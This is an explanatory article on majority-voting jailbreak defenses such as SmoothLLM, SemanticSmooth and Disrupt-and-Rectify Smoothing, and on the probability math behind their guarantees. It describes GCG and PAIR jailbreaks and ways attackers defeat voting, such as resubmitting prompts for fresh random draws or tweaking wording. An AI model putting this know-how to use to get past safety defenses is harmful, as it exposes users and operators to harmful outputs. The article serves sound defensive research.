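# Majority voting over perturbed prompts as a jailbreak defense: the probabilistic guarantee and its assumptions

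## How a voting defense works and what it promises

Majority voting over perturbed prompts is a defense for large language models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers. The defense makes several copies of the user's prompt, alters each copy at random, has the model answer every copy, and follows the majority among the answers. The best-known example, SmoothLLM, appeared in October 2023. It includes a formula for the probability that an attack fails, which later researchers have extended while disputing how much it covers.

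### Jailbreaks and the prompts that carry them

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model fulfill such a request despite that training. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term by purpose, as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Calculating how often a defense works requires a definition by result instead, in which a prompt counts as a jailbreak only if the model produces the requested content.

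To state that result exactly, *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) splits the attacked prompt into two strings. The goal G is the harmful request, which a well-trained model refuses when it stands alone. The suffix S is text that the attacker appends, so the whole prompt is P = [G; S]. A judge function, JB, takes a response R and returns 1 if the response is jailbroken and 0 if it is safe. Researchers sometimes label responses by hand, but more often they use a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", a trained classifier, or a second language model that grades the first. A phrase search detects whether the model refused, which is not quite the same as whether the response is harmful, so under some judges a 1 means that the model accepted the request, and under others that the response is jailbroken.

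With a judge in hand, an attack method gets a score. The attack success rate (ASR) over a set of n goals and suffixes is the fraction that succeed:

ASR = (1/n) · [JB(LLM(P₁)) + … + JB(LLM(Pₙ))]

LLM(P) is the model's response to the prompt P. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured over a set of attack prompts, each of which counts as either a success or a failure.

Attacks differ in what the added text looks like. A token-level attack uses a computer-optimized string of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input, and the string often reads as nonsense. The standard example is GCG, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced. Its suffixes are jumbles of words and symbols. A semantic attack uses fluent language and works through meaning or framing. One example is PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models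 in Twenty Queries* (2023), which uses one language model to write readable prompts that attack another.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, give a stricter test for semantic attacks. The prompt must be about as predictable as ordinary text and contain no short stretch whose removal would neutralize the attack. Under this test, the notation [G; S] fits a semantic attack poorly, since there may be no separate suffix. The boundary between token-level and semantic attacks is also not fully settled. Pratap and colleagues classify PAIR as token-level, while Robey and colleagues call it semantic, which is the more usual classification.

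### SmoothLLM, step by step

SmoothLLM wraps an existing model without retraining it. It only sends prompts and reads answers, so a developer can use it with a closed commercial model as easily as with an open one. Its three settings are the number of copies N, the share q of the prompt that it alters in each copy, and the vote threshold γ.

The first step is perturbation. Take a harmless prompt, `Suggest three good names for a grey cat.`, which is 40 characters long, and let q be 10%. Each copy then receives four new characters; for a prompt of m characters the number is qm, rounded down. Robey and colleagues define three ways of placing them:

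- *Insert* picks four characters at random and adds a new one after each: `Sugg3est threep good na&mes for a greyV cat.`
- *Swap* overwrites four characters scattered through the prompt: `Sug7est thre% good namPs for a grey c!t.`
- *Patch* overwrites four characters in a row: `Suggest three good names for a Z?w8 cat.`

The new characters are drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 100 printable characters, so each swap has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the original character in place. All three operations can alter any part of the prompt. They damage the goal as well as any suffix, because the defense has no information about where a suffix begins or whether there is one.

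The defense alters characters in the prompt because the suffixes of token-level attacks tend to stop working when a few of their characters change, while a model can usually still read a question with some typing errors. A single altered copy is unreliable because the changes may miss the part of the suffix that matters. Using several copies makes it more likely that the attack fails in most of them. A larger q disrupts the suffix more, but it also makes a harmless question harder to read.

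In the second and third steps, the model answers every copy and the judge labels every answer. Suppose N is 5, the defense uses swaps, and the judge is a simple search for refusal phrases. One run on the cat prompt might go as follows.

| Copy | Perturbed prompt | Response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Sug7est thre% good namPs for a grey c!t.` | Three names | 1 |
| 2 | `Suggest Qhree go&d names fOr a grey cat,` | Three names | 1 |
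| 3 | `Suggest three good nxmzs for a grey k4t.` | An apology ("I'm sorry") and a request to rephrase | 0 |
| 4 | `Su(gest three good names1for a gr#y ca;.` | Three names | 1 |
| 5 | `Suggest thr9e gooK names for W grey cBt.` | Three names | 1 |

The fourth step is the vote. The defense computes the share of responses with label 1 and compares it with γ, which Robey and colleagues set to 1/2 unless they state otherwise. The outcome V is 1 if the share is greater than γ, and 0 otherwise. Here the share is 4/5, so V = 1. A tie counts as safe because the inequality is strict. With ten copies and γ = 1/2, for example, an attack needs at least six jailbroken responses to succeed.

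Finally, the defense returns a random response from those whose labels agree with the vote. The cat owner gets one of the four lists of names, which answers a damaged copy of the prompt because the original never reaches the model. A judge that looked for harmful content would have labelled all five responses 0, making the vote 0. The defense would then have drawn from all five, with a one-in-five chance of returning the apology.

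Suppose an attack prompt gets harmful answers from four of the five copies. The vote V is then 1, and in its last step SmoothLLM returns one of those four answers rather than a refusal, so the defense has failed. The rule makes more sense for honest users, because with a judge that searches for refusals, refusing whenever V = 1 would have turned the cat owner away too. If only two of the five copies produce harmful answers, V is 0, and neither of those answers can reach the user. The label of the returned response always equals V, so whether the defense holds depends entirely on the vote.

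The defense requires N model calls for every prompt. NIST lists SmoothLLM among the measures available once a model is in use, and names the extra calls and a possible loss of answer quality as drawbacks.

### From noisy images to repaired prompts

The scheme is based on randomized smoothing, a technique for image classifiers. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each, and takes the most frequent label. For image classifiers, this yields a worst-case certificate, a proof that no change to the picture within a stated size can alter the decision. Robey and colleagues acknowledge the connection but do not consider the two methods directly comparable. An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text of any length with no single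 correct answer. Randomized smoothing also typically uses hundreds or thousands of copies of an image, while SmoothLLM usually uses no more than 20 copies of a prompt.

The first version of the SmoothLLM paper dates from 5 October 2023, and Robey, Wong and colleagues (2025) published the final one in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The published abstract describes SmoothLLM as "an algorithm" that "offers improved robustness", a weaker claim than in a June 2024 revision, which still called it the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks and credited it with state-of-the-art robustness.

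Random typing errors are a crude tool, and they make harmless questions harder to answer. That complaint led to SemanticSmooth, which Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, built on the same sequence of perturbing, voting and responding. (Robey is a co-author.) In place of character noise, SemanticSmooth rewrites each copy in a way that should preserve its meaning. It has seven rewrites to choose from:

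- correcting the spelling and grammar
- putting the verbs into the past tense
- replacing words with synonyms
- translating the prompt into another language
- summarizing it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it with headings and lists

A paraphrase of the cat prompt might read `What would be three nice names for a grey cat?` The model produces the rewrites itself when instructed to, and it samples its words randomly, so the same instruction can give a different rewrite each time.

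How well a rewrite works depends on the prompt. Spelling correction changes much of a nonsensical suffix but leaves a fluent semantic attack almost untouched, while a summary may drop the fictional frame on which a semantic attack depends. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to assign each of the seven rewrites a probability based on the prompt. Training rewards refusals of attack prompts and correct answers to harmless ones. It scores one rewritten copy at a time instead of a full vote, which reduces computation. As in SmoothLLM, the defense then returns a random response from those that agree with the majority.

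*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two approaches. The defense first disrupts each copy, with character changes like SmoothLLM's or by inserting, substituting or deleting whole words. It then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites, chosen at random or by a trained network. A spelling correction would probably turn copy 3 in the table back into a question about a cat. Lin, Niu and colleagues add the repair because they argue that a prompt full of random characters is unlike anything in a model's training data, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. They base it on denoised smoothing, which refines the image technique by cleaning each noisy picture before classifying it.

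Lin and colleagues argue that the repair does not undo the disruption and restore the attack, because the disruption changes a few words locally while the rewrite is based on the meaning of the whole prompt. In their printed examples, the repaired prompts do differ a good deal from the originals.

As usual, a judge then labels acceptances 1 and refusals 0 for the vote, but the defense chooses its response differently from SmoothLLM. If at least half of the responses are refusals, it returns one of them at random. Otherwise, it discards the answers to the copies and returns the model's answer to the original question, so an honest user gets a reply to what they asked.

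### The defense success probability

What SmoothLLM promises is a high value of one number, the defense success probability (DSP). For a given prompt P it is the probability that the voting defense is not jailbroken:

DSP(P) = Pr[JB(SmoothLLM(P)) = 0]

The returned response has the same label as the vote, so this is the probability that V = 0. Lin and colleagues also define their DSP as the probability that the vote is a refusal.

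The meaning of such a number depends on what is random in it. In the definition of Robey and colleagues, the only random element is the defense's own draw of N perturbed copies. The prompt is fixed, and so are the model and the judge. The five copies in the table were one draw, and a second run on the same prompt would damage other characters and might end in a different vote. (A model that samples its wording adds some randomness of its own, which the definition leaves out by treating the model as a function with one response per prompt.)

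A DSP of 0.99 means that if one sent the same attack prompt to the defense many times, about 99 runs in 100 would end safely. The figure applies only to that prompt, and another prompt's DSP may be much lower, so it is not the share of all attacks that the defense stops. It also applies only to a single run. Each resubmission is a new random draw, so over 100 independent runs the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If one runs a set of attack prompts through the defense once each, the expected ASR is the average of 1 − DSP over the set.

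Robey and colleagues derive their formula for the DSP from N and the single-copy defense probability α, which is the chance that one perturbed copy gets a response that the judge labels 0. The guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile under perturbation, that the judge labels responses correctly, that the copies are independent, and that the prompt stays fixed while the defense draws them. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) loosen the fragility requirement so that a small share of damaged suffixes may still succeed. They also specify that a fixed prompt means the attacker has no access to the random seeds behind the perturbations and cannot adjust the suffix to the copies within a single run.

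## How a majority vote turns one copy's odds into a guarantee

The formula for the DSP starts from α, the chance that a single altered copy of an attack prompt gets a safe label. Robey and colleagues calculate α from an assumption about how easily the suffix breaks, but the formula holds however α is obtained, as long as all N copies have the same α and their votes are independent.

### Adding up the votes

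A label of 0 is a safe vote, and a label of 1 is a jailbreak vote. With the usual threshold of γ = 1/2, the defense holds when at least half of the N votes are safe. It therefore needs at least ⌈N/2⌉ safe votes (N/2 rounded up), such as three out of five or five out of ten.

Robey and colleagues compare the votes to N flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. Suppose N is 3 and α is 0.8. All three votes are safe with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The chance that the first two are safe and the last is a jailbreak vote is 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, and since the single jailbreak vote could fall on any of the three copies, the chance of exactly two safe votes is three times that, or 0.384. Two safe votes are enough, so the DSP is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. For any N, the same count gives

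DSP = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, with t running from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Here t is the number of safe votes, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The sum is the upper tail of a binomial distribution. With ten copies, the sum comes to the following.

| α | DSP for N = 10 | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.367 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.623 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.834 | 17% |
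| 0.7 | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.994 | 0.6% |

At α = 0.8, an attack that gets past one copy in five gets past the vote only about once in 157 runs. At α = 0.4, the vote is slightly worse than a single copy, blocking the attack with probability 0.367 instead of 0.4.

The DSP always rises with α, so putting a lower bound on α into the formula gives a lower bound on the DSP. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use the formula this way in an example where an organization wants a DSP of at least 95% against GCG on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They conclude that ten copies are typically sufficient. Three would be enough, because their settings put α at about 0.93 or higher, and at 0.93 the formula gives 0.986 for three copies and more than 0.9999 for ten. Almost all of the protection in this example comes from the high α rather than from the vote.

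### Condorcet's jury theorem

The same sum appears in the problem of how a jury's reliability depends on its size, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet raised in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the modern statement. If an odd number of jurors vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right increases with the number of jurors and converges to 1. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) adds the other two cases. If each juror's probability of being right is below one half, the chance of a correct majority falls towards 0 as the jury grows, and if it is exactly one half, the chance stays at one half.

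When a voting defense faces an attack, the jurors are the copies, the correct verdict is "safe", and each juror's reliability is α. For odd N, the formula gives these DSP values.

| N | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.648 | 0.896 |
| 11 | 0.247 | 0.500 | 0.753 | 0.988 |
| 21 | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.826 | 0.999 |

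Adding two copies to an odd number of them shows why the dividing line is one half. The two new votes can change the outcome only if the old vote was decided by a margin of one. The safe side goes from losing to winning if it was one vote behind and both new votes are safe. It goes from winning to losing if it was one vote ahead and both new votes are jailbreak votes. The probabilities of these two events differ in only one factor, which is α for the first and 1 − α for the second. So the change to a safe outcome is more likely exactly when α is above one half.

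Extra copies strengthen the defense against only some prompts. Against a prompt with α = 0.4, using 21 model calls instead of one lowers the chance of stopping the attack from 40% to 17%. The operator cannot know in advance whether extra copies will help against a given prompt.

Condorcet's limit is also less reassuring when the number of copies, N, is small. For any α above one half, a large enough N brings the DSP as close to 1 as desired. But at α = 0.6 it takes about 65 copies to reach 0.95, and SmoothLLM usually runs with 20 or fewer. With 20 copies, a DSP of 0.95 requires an α of about 0.65. The theorem also assumes independent votes, which may not hold when all the votes come from one model reading variants of one prompt.

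### The tie rule

Jury theorists usually assume an odd number of voters to avoid ties. SmoothLLM also allows even numbers, and Robey and colleagues use 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 copies in the experiments where they vary N. A tie counts as a successful defense in both SmoothLLM and Lin and colleagues' Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing.

With ten copies and α = 0.6, the votes split five to five in 20% of runs, and the DSP of 0.834 counts all of those runs as successes for the defense. If ties went to the attacker, the DSP would be 0.633. If a fair coin settled them, it would be 0.733, which is exactly the DSP for nine copies. So the tenth copy improves the result only because ties go to the defense.

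For even N, the formula gives these values.

| N | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.688 | 0.821 | 0.973 |
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.623 | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.245 | 0.588 | 0.872 | 0.999 |

Condorcet's pattern remains, but adding copies can lower the DSP even when α is above one half. At α = 0.6, two copies do better than four or ten. Ties become rarer as N grows, which reduces the advantage from the tie rule, so adding copies helps only if the gain from a larger vote exceeds that loss. Going from an even N to N + 2 raises the DSP only if α is greater than (N + 2)/(2N + 2). That threshold is 2/3 when N is 2, about 0.55 when N is 10, and approaches one half as N grows.

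Two copies are the extreme case. An attack then needs both votes, so

DSP = 1 − (1 − α)².

Two voters who disagree have no majority, so the result depends on how ties are broken. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that if ties are broken at random, the pair is right with a probability equal to the average of the two voters' individual probabilities. For two copies with the same α, that average is α, so a vote with random tie-breaking would be no better than a single copy. The improvement of α(1 − α) therefore comes entirely from the tie rule.

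Robey and colleagues present the case N = 2 as the robustness gained from "one extra query", since an undefended model needs one call and SmoothLLM with N = 2 needs two. With q = 10% and swaps, the ASR of GCG falls from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2, both open models. These reductions are large for one extra query, but they reflect two changes. The defense damages the prompt, which an undefended model receives intact, and it also requires the attack to succeed on both calls.

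How much of the sevenfold reduction on Vicuna comes from the tie rule depends on how much the attack prompts differ. If every prompt had the same α, an ASR of 13.9% would mean that (1 − α)² = 0.139, so a single damaged copy would have had an ASR of about 37%. Damaging the prompt would then account for a factor of 2.6 and the tie rule for a factor of 2.7. If some prompts nearly always still work after the damage and the rest nearly never do, a second copy adds almost nothing, and the ASR for a single copy would already have been close to 13.9%. The tie rule therefore accounts for between 0 and 23 percentage points of the fall, and none of the fall comes from a majority outvoting a minority. A run with N = 1 would show the actual split.

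Lin and colleagues also compare two copies with ten. They report that GCG succeeds 49.4% of the time on their undefended model. Depending on the type of perturbation, they find that it succeeds 0.5% to 1.0% of the time against two copies and 0% to 0.8% against ten. They infer that the DSP is not very sensitive to N. The tie rule probably helps explain this, because an attack needs both votes with two copies but only six of the ten votes with ten.

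That strictness can hurt honest users if the judge looks for refusals. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question in 10% of altered copies. With one copy, the user gets a refusal 10% of the time. With two copies, a single refusal forces a tie, so the rate rises to 19%. With ten copies, a tie requires five refusals, and five or more occur in only 0.16% of runs. The two-copy vote therefore mostly makes the system refuse more often, while the ten-copy vote helps both the defense and the honest user, as long as α is high for attacks and the refusal rate is low for harmless prompts.

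One can push the rule further by changing γ. Robey and colleagues also try γ = (N − 1)/N, under which the vote declares a jailbreak only if all N votes are jailbreak votes. The chance of a safe vote is then 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. At α = 0.4 and N = 10 it is 0.994, compared with 0.367 under the ordinary threshold, and Condorcet's dividing line at one half disappears, since every additional copy now helps. With two copies this threshold is 1/2, so the standard SmoothLLM at N = 2 already follows the unanimity rule. (The variant also changes which response the user receives, so for larger N the expression describes the vote alone and is no longer the DSP.)

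### The condition from Hoeffding's inequality

Lin and colleagues take a different route from α to the DSP. Their Theorem 1 applies to any defense that perturbs a prompt N times and takes a majority vote, and it concerns the α that such a defense needs in order to reach a chosen DSP of 1 − ε. The condition is

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

The theorem relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result that limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. For N independent votes that are each 0 or 1, the sum exceeds its expected value by s or more with probability at most e^(−2s²/N) (Weisstein, *Hoeffding Inequality*, MathWorld).

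To apply this, count the jailbreak votes. Their expected number is (1 − α)N. If α is above one half, this is less than N/2, and the defense fails only if the actual number exceeds N/2. The count must then overshoot its expected value by more than N(α − 1/2). Putting that amount in place of s gives

chance of failure ≤ e^(−2N(α − 1/2)²).

If the right-hand side is at most ε, the DSP is at least 1 − ε. Solving for α gives the condition in the theorem.

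The trade-offs are easier to see in the inequality than in a binomial sum. The bound on the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows, at a rate proportional to the square of α's margin over one half, so a defense with half the margin needs four times as many copies for the same bound.

However, it is a very loose way to calculate the DSP. The table below lists the α that each method requires for a DSP of 0.95 (ε = 0.05).

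| N | α needed under the Hoeffding condition | α needed under the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none is high enough | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With ten copies, a prompt that just meets the Hoeffding condition actually has about a 0.0003 chance of getting through, roughly 170 times smaller than the theorem's bound of 0.05. The gap narrows as N grows, but voting defenses use the small values of N at the top of the table. For a prompt with α = 0.8, the condition requires 17 copies, while the exact formula gives a 0.95 chance of blocking the prompt with seven, or with two if ties count as blocks.

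The condition also cannot certify an ε smaller than e^(−N/2), because α cannot exceed 1. For ten copies this limit is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so the guaranteed DSP is at most about 0.993, even for an attack that never survives perturbation and whose true DSP is therefore 1.

Lin and colleagues call the result "a tight bound" and write that to ensure a DSP of at least 1 − ε "it is required that" α satisfy the condition. Neither description is accurate. The proof shows that the condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. A prompt with α = 0.8 and N = 10 is a counterexample, because it misses the condition for ε = 0.05 and still has a DSP of 0.994. The bound is not tight either. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding’s inequalities*, recounts that Hoeffding's general bounds were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them. But this problem doesn't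 need a sharper inequality. Inequalities are useful when the exact distribution is unknown or unwieldy, whereas the distribution for N independent votes that share one α is binomial, and a computer can add up its terms instantly. The exact formula covers just as many kinds of perturbation, since it also makes no reference to how the defense alters the prompt.

The printed proof also contains a slip, though the theorem is correct as stated. The proof starts from the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits deviations in both directions and has an extra factor of 2 in front of the exponential. Lin and colleagues therefore choose a deviation that contains ln(2/ε), but the next line has ln(1/ε) instead. If they had kept the factor, the condition for N = 10 and ε = 0.05 would require an α of 0.93 instead of 0.89. The theorem holds without the factor because only an excess of jailbreak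 votes can hurt the defense, so the one-sided inequality, which has no factor of 2, is enough.

### Repeated submissions

All of these probabilities, exact or bounded, describe a single run, and an attacker whose prompt fails can simply send it again. If the defense draws fresh copies each time, the runs are independent for a fixed prompt, and the chance of at least one success in r submissions is

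1 − DSPʳ.

The 63% chance over 100 submissions at a DSP of 0.99 comes from this formula. At that DSP, the chance is about 10% after ten submissions and passes 50% at the 69th. It rises much faster when the DSP is lower. The prompt with α = 0.4 and N = 10, whose DSP is 0.367, has a 95% chance of getting through at least once in three submissions.

To keep the attacker's chance of success over 100 submissions below 5%, the defense needs a DSP of at least 0.9995 for each one. More copies can achieve this when α is high. At α = 0.8, the attacker's chance over 100 submissions is 47% with ten copies, 5.5% with twenty, and 3.4% with 22. Going from ten copies to 22 raises the number of model calls for those submissions from 1,000 to 2,200, and every honest user's prompt also takes more than twice as many calls to answer. At α = 0.6, the number of copies needed becomes impractical, since even with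 twenty copies the defense fails on a single submission 13% of the time.

A defense could also reuse the same random draws for identical prompts, for example by computing them from the prompt's text. Resending a prompt would then produce the same result, at least if the model's own responses do not vary. The attacker could still get new draws by making a small change that leaves the attack working, such as replacing a word in the request. Limiting how often one account may submit similar prompts would help more, but how well this works depends on how easily the attacker can open another account, which the binomial formula does not include.

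## Estimating an attack's success probability from the votes

The DSP formula takes α as given, but an operator who receives a prompt does not know its α and can only estimate it from the votes. If seven of ten perturbed copies get safe labels, the natural guess is that α is about 0.7. The operator can also use the votes to estimate how far off that guess may be.

### The vote share as an estimate

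Each vote is a jailbreak vote with probability 1 − α, so the expected share of jailbreak votes is 1 − α as well. The share is therefore an unbiased estimate of the attack's chance of success on a single copy. It may be too high or too low in any one run, but its average over many runs is correct. If the votes are independent, the typical size of the miss is the standard error:

standard error = √(α(1 − α) / N).

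For a prompt with α = 0.8, the standard error is 0.13 with ten copies and 0.09 with twenty. Halving it takes four times as many copies, and reducing it to 0.01 would take 1,600.

Since α is unknown, people usually substitute the observed share into the formula. If the votes are unanimous, such as ten safe votes out of ten, this gives a standard error of zero, even though α is still uncertain. Pratap and colleagues avoid this problem in their own success rates by using Wilson intervals, which behave better for shares near 0 or 1.

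### Deciding and measuring

To decide which response to return, SmoothLLM only needs to check whether the share exceeds γ. Measuring the attack's strength requires finding the value of α, which is much harder.

A ten-copy vote blocks an attack prompt almost every time whether α is 0.95 or 0.99, but the ten votes give little evidence of which value is correct. A prompt with α = 0.95 gets past a single copy five times as often as one with α = 0.99, yet it still gets a unanimous safe vote in 60% of runs, compared with 90% for the other.

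Robey and colleagues describe the average of the votes as an estimate of whether perturbed prompts jailbreak the model, but their algorithm calculates no margin of error. The algorithm can make a decision without one because the DSP already accounts for the randomness in sampling the perturbed prompts. The margin matters when someone wants to infer from the votes how the same prompt would fare next time.

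### What a unanimous vote shows

The standard tool for estimating an attack's success probability from the votes is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It uses exact binomial probabilities, so it also works for small N.

Suppose that all N votes are safe. For a given α, this happens with probability α^N. Now choose an allowed error δ, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. If α^N is below δ, a unanimous vote would be too surprising, so the bound rules that α out. The smallest value that survives satisfies α^N = δ, which gives

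lower bound on α = δ^(1/N).

The confidence level means that if the procedure is run many times on the same prompt, the bound exceeds the true α at most 5% of the time.

| Unanimous safe votes | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.398 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.501 |
| 20 | 0.861 | 0.794 | 0.708 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 |

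At 95% confidence, ten refusals out of ten show only that α exceeds about 0.74, so the attack might still get past one copy in four. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on α drops to just above one half.

With α at 0.741, the binomial formula for ten copies gives a DSP of 0.977. A unanimous vote is therefore compatible with a prompt that beats the defense in 2.3% of runs, and such a prompt has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 submissions. With twenty copies, a unanimous vote raises the bound on α to 0.861, and a prompt with that α beats the defense in about 0.002% of runs.

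When some votes are unsafe, the bound is the α at which the chance of getting at least the observed number of safe votes equals δ. The bounds for ten copies at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Safe votes out of 10 | Estimate of α | Lower bound on α | DSP at the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.741 | 0.977 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.843 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.393 | 0.350 |

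An 8–2 vote gives an estimate of 0.8 for α, which would imply a DSP of 0.994. But the vote cannot rule out an α slightly below one half, where adding more copies would eventually help the attacker.

### The smallest vote that can show a majority

We can conclude from the votes that most perturbed copies are safe only if the lower confidence bound on α exceeds one half. With too few copies, the bound cannot exceed one half even if every vote is safe. If α were one half, five votes out of five would be safe with probability 1/32, or 3.1%. This is below 5%, so five safe votes out of five are enough to put the one-sided 95% lower bound above one half.

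A two-sided bound suits someone who does not know beforehand which side will win. It splits the 5% chance of error into 2.5% for a bound that is too high and 2.5% for one that is too low. Five unanimous votes are no longer enough, because their probability of 3.1% is above 2.5%, but six are, because their probability is 1/64, or 1.6%. Pratap and colleagues state this minimum of six, using the formula (δ/2)^(1/N). They also apply the formula to SemanticSmooth with seven copies, where a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of 0.590.

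Pratap and colleagues present the Clopper-Pearson bound as part of how SmoothLLM combines its votes. SmoothLLM does not calculate this bound, so an operator can run the defense with two copies. The minimum number of copies applies only to someone drawing a statistical conclusion about α from a single run.

### Sample sizes and abstention in image smoothing

Image classifiers with randomized smoothing use far more copies than SmoothLLM, partly because they have a different goal. Their smoothed classifier is defined as the label that would win a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, so a finite vote only approximates that label and may get it wrong. SmoothLLM is defined by the finite vote itself, so its result with ten copies doesn't approximate an ideal one.

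*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives separate procedures for deciding and measuring. The first, PREDICT, classifies n noisy copies and tests whether the leading label's advantage over the runner-up could plausibly come from an even split. If it could, PREDICT abstains. This keeps the chance of returning a wrong label below δ, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

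The second procedure, CERTIFY, uses 100 copies to pick a label and then 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on that label's probability. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. It needs so many copies because the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the image can alter the decision, becomes large only when the bound is very close to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that even if all copies agree, certifying a radius of four times the noise level takes on the order of 100,000 copies.

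SmoothLLM's sample is far smaller than these, but the largest image samples are used for a measurement that SmoothLLM doesn't attempt. PREDICT is a fairer comparison, and it can run on 100 copies. With only ten copies at δ = 0.001, though, even PREDICT would abstain on every input. Its test is two-sided, and if each vote were equally likely to go either way, all ten would agree with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.002, which is above δ.

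A voting defense could abstain under a looser standard. With ten copies and δ = 0.05, the test requires at least nine votes on one side. If the defense treats every abstention as a refusal, an attack needs nine jailbreak votes instead of six, which is the same as raising γ to 0.8. For an attack prompt with α = 0.4, this lowers the chance of success from 63% to 4.6%. When the judge looks for refusals, the defense also refuses harmless questions more often. If the model refuses a harmless question in 10% of altered copies, the defense's chance of refusing it rises from 0.16% to 26%.

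Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can make PREDICT abstain by choosing an image for which the vote is nearly even. This is a weakness in a classifier that has to return a label, but it matters less in a jailbreak defense that refuses when it abstains, since the attacker would only get their own request refused.

### Certifying with fewer samples

The estimate may not need 100,000 copies. The gap between the observed share and its lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the first copies narrow it most. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that image classifiers could be certified with 10 to 100 times fewer samples at the same confidence, commonly losing only about 20% of the certified radius.

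Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend this result to models that take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. A second model judges each answer harmful or harmless, so there are again only two possible votes. Their scaling law compares the average radius from n samples with the radius that unlimited samples would give:

ratio ≈ 1 − 1.64 · z / √n.

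Here z depends on the confidence level and is about 3.29 for δ = 0.001. The law predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. It was tested by adding noise to the image that accompanied harmful requests to LLaVA 1.6, an open model. On average, 100 samples gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 samples and about half of the radius from 10,000, close to the predicted 55% and 49%. With the copies running in parallel on four A100 processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds.

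These savings do not extend to votes over ten or twenty samples. The law relies on a normal approximation, which Seferis and colleagues assume only from about 30 samples, and on most inputs having a majority probability above 0.7. At δ = 0.001, the predicted ratio is zero at about 29 samples and negative for fewer. The experiment also added Gaussian noise only to images. Seferis and colleagues leave noise on a prompt's characters or words to future work, because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise.

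*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies decisions about text, including decisions under character noise modelled on SmoothLLM. Chen, Wei and colleagues use a language model to detect harmful prompts, so they don't have to generate and judge a full response for every perturbed copy. Even so, they draw 1,000,000 samples per prompt to obtain a Clopper-Pearson bound at 99% confidence. Computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

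Chen and colleagues recalculated their bounds for smaller samples, keeping the observed shares fixed. For noise that masks random tokens, the average certified radius was 1.64 tokens with either 1,000,000 or 100,000 samples, and 1.39 with 10,000. Reducing the sample a hundredfold shrank the radius by only about 15%, but 10,000 samples is still 500 times as many as a twenty-copy vote uses.

A developer can measure α offline, so that users still wait for only ten copies. With ten copies, the earlier target of a 0.9995 DSP, set for an attacker who submits 100 times, requires an α of about 0.876. To show at 95% confidence that a known attack prompt meets this standard, the developer needs 23 safe votes out of 23. But the developer has to test each prompt separately and cannot test prompts that attackers have not yet written.

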